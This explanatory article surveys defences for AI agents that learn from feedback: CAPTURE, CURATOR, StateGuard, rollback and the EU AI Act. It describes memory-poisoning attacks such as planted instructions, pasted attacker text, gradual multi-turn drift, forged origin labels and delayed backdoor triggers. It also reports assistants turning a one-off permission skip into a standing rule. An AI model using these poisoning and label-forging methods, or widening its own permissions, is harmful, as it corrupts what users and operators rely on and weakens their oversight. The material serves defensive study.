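CAPTURE was slightly worse than the channel filter against instructions planted in documents, which succeeded 7.0% of the time against CAPTURE and 4.8% against the filter. Its advantage came from attacks in which the user pasted an attacker's text into the chat. These succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter, which treated the pasted text as the user's own words, and 17.5% against CAPTURE. Even so, pasted text accounted for 50.7% of all successful attacks on CAPTURE. Another 21% came from attackers who repeated a small change over many turns,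 which looks much like a person slowly changing their mind.

The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's published weights. For each planted claim, the attacker generated 32 rewordings and used the one the copy was most likely to accept. This more than doubled the attack's success rate, to 24.7%. The channel filter's rate was 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Against this attacker, CAPTURE's remaining advantage over the filter is that it follows more of the genuine updates.

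Keeping the gate's weights secret would presumably help. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the gate's design wrote 240 attacks, which succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. Hossain and colleagues also collected real conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks and added attacks afterwards. These attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the filter, but with so few people, that difference is too small to tell the two apart.

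The origin label remains useful inside a learned gate. Removing the label raised the rate of successful attacks on CAPTURE by 14 points, and removing the gate raised it by 22. But CAPTURE protects only written memories, and Hossain and colleagues did not study feedback that changes a model's weights.

### An origin gate that depends on honest labels

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, let the label carry more of the defence. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memories of agents that run on small devices and share lessons with each other. It scores each memory as

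score = (value − λ × harm) / size in bytes

The value estimates how much the memory will help with future tasks. The harm is the sum of two risks: that the memory is too specific to an unrelated past task, and that its source is doubtful. For the second risk, CURATOR checks whether the memory came from outside, from another agent or from the agent itself, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and whether it reads like an instruction. The setting λ determines the weight given to harm.

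Scoring memories on usefulness alone would keep poisoned ones, because attackers write them to be useful on chosen requests. Suppose a planted memory has a value of 0.8 and a source risk of 0.9, with no other harm. If λ is 1, the score is negative, and CURATOR rejects the memory. If the attacker makes the memory look like the agent's own conclusion and the source risk falls to 0.2, the score is positive, and CURATOR may accept it.

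In the experiments, four poisoned memories were enough for 75% of attacks to succeed in a system that kept everything. CURATOR reduced the success rate to zero, and it stayed there with two to fifteen poisoned memories. When Wu and colleagues removed the source risk from the score, the rate returned to 75%, while the agent's task accuracy hardly changed.

The zero success rate depended on accurate origin labels. When the attacker forged them so that poisoned memories seemed to come from the agent itself, up to 30% of attacks succeeded. If the software labels every reflection as the agent's own work, an attacker may not need to forge anything, because a rule the agent draws from a user's misleading story automatically gets the trusted label.

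Wu and colleagues also ran CURATOR on three connected devices, two of which controlled robot arms. Poisoned lessons passed between agents succeeded 2–3% of the time with the source check and 62–64% without it. CURATOR also removes the lowest-scoring memories whenever space runs out. In a simulated group of agents, this reduced poisoned memories that had already been admitted to a fifth of their original level within three rounds.

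### Checking what the agent has written

A gate can also examine the change itself, whatever feedback led to it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to OpenClaw, an assistant that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. The paper focuses mainly on ordinary conversations with no attacker. For example, a user in a hurry might tell the assistant to send one message without asking first, and the assistant might save this as a general rule.

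The researchers simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns and scored the resulting changes to the files. They gave each changed file three severity ratings from 0 to 3, for weakening requirements to ask permission, widening tool use, and skipping safety checks. To get the harm score, they averaged each file's three ratings, multiplied the average by the file's importance (1 to 3), and added up the results for all files. An edit to the main memory file, which has an importance of 3, scores 3 if its ratings are 3, 0 and 0.

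Ordinary conversations produced average scores of 3.9 to 6.7, depending on the model. Planting an instruction often made little difference. Kimi K2.5, for instance, scored 4.52 without an attack and 4.64 with the most harmful one. Conversations based on real chat logs scored lower but still produced risky edits with every model.

Their defence, StateGuard, compares the files before and after each interaction. Language models check the added lines, and the software restores the old text if they flag an addition as risky. The average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.14 when three auditing models decided by majority vote, using instructions that named the three kinds of harm. StateGuard missed only 4–5% of risky edits and cost less than half a cent per conversation. A filter that looked for unnatural text missed at least 90%, because the risky edits read like ordinary notes.

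But StateGuard also undid 49–61% of harmless edits, so the assistant lost about half of what it should have remembered. Xu and colleagues suggest holding back a suspicious edit and asking the user to confirm it. If 10 out of 100 edits were risky and StateGuard flagged 59% of the harmless ones, the user would face about 63 questions, 53 of them unnecessary. CAPTURE interrupts the user much less often but lets more attacks through. An operator could reserve a check as strict as StateGuard for edits that extend the agent's permissions and use a looser one for writing-style preferences.

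### Testing changes that reach everyone

When a change affects all users, asking one of them doesn't help, so the operator has to test it. Held-out tests use questions the agent didn't learn from and answers from a source the operator trusts. Each proposed change needs its own test, because a harmful edit can pass validation when it's tested together with a useful one.

A test with few questions misses small losses in accuracy. An agent that would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly will typically see its score on a random 100 of them vary by four or five points through luck. A one-point loss would pass unnoticed, and ten such losses in a row could lower accuracy by ten points without any single version failing the test. The operator should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one.

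Staged release gives a change to a small share of users before everyone gets it. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, but it can miss rare ones. If a false lesson affects one conversation in 10,000 and the shop tries the new version on 5,000 conversations, there is a 61% chance that the fault won't appear. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using the trigger.

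The trial's measure of success should also be independent of the feedback that produced the change, which it wasn't in OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update. To test a new rule about returns, the shop could have its returns team read a sample of the trial conversations instead of counting thumbs-ups.

### Removing what a bad rater taught

Some false lessons will pass every test, so the operator also needs to be able to restore a snapshot, a stored copy of the agent's weights, memories, skills and instructions at one moment. Restoring a snapshot also removes the good lessons learned since it was taken, so the operator must store the feedback records and know which of them went into each version.

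Removing one person's influence from written memory is fairly simple if every note lists its sources. The shop deletes the notes that rest only on that person's feedback and has the agent rewrite those that also rest on other people's. The list must include indirect sources so that the shop can also find notes the agent wrote after acting on a poisoned one.

In a model's weights, the influence of different people is mixed together. Subtracting a bad rater's update doesn't fully remove their influence, because that update also affected every later one. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and a bad rater's feedback raises it to 8. Honest feedback then moves the weight halfway to 10, from 8 to 9. Subtracting the 8 leaves 1, but without the bad rater, the honest feedback would have moved the weight from 0 to 5.

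The dependable way to undo bad feedback is to return to a snapshot from before it arrived and repeat the training without it. This can take a lot of computation if the problem went unnoticed for months. The repeated training may also be less effective than the original, because the stored feedback was given on what the poisoned versions wrote. Cursor's engineers found that feedback works best for training the model that prompted it.

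Operators can make a user's influence on the model easier to remove by keeping it separate from other users' influence from the start. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay the same. If each user trains a separate one, deleting it removes everything that user taught the model. But users then can't benefit from each other's feedback, and separate training was slower than shared training in the OpenClaw-RL experiment.

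A compromise is to divide the raters into, say, 20 groups, train one adapter for each group and combine their results. Removing one rater then requires retraining only one adapter. But if an attacker's 50 accounts are assigned at random, they will end up in about 18 of the 20 groups, and the operator will have to retrain nearly every adapter to remove them. Assigning accounts that look related to the same group would limit the retraining, if the operator can recognise them.

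### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act has a rule for systems that keep learning, but only those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A hiring agent could create such a loop if it learned from recruiters' choices among candidates it had selected, because the recruiters would never see the people it had wrongly left out.

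The article also requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These requirements seem to cover a stranger who plants false feedback on a web page, but it is less clear whether they cover a customer who is allowed to rate the agent and does so dishonestly. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, quarantine or any other method.

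These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

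A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't specify whether months of learning from users could count as such a change. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, providers of high-risk systems should also monitor them after release, partly to deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. The camping shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't require the shop to check who taught its agent the returns policy.
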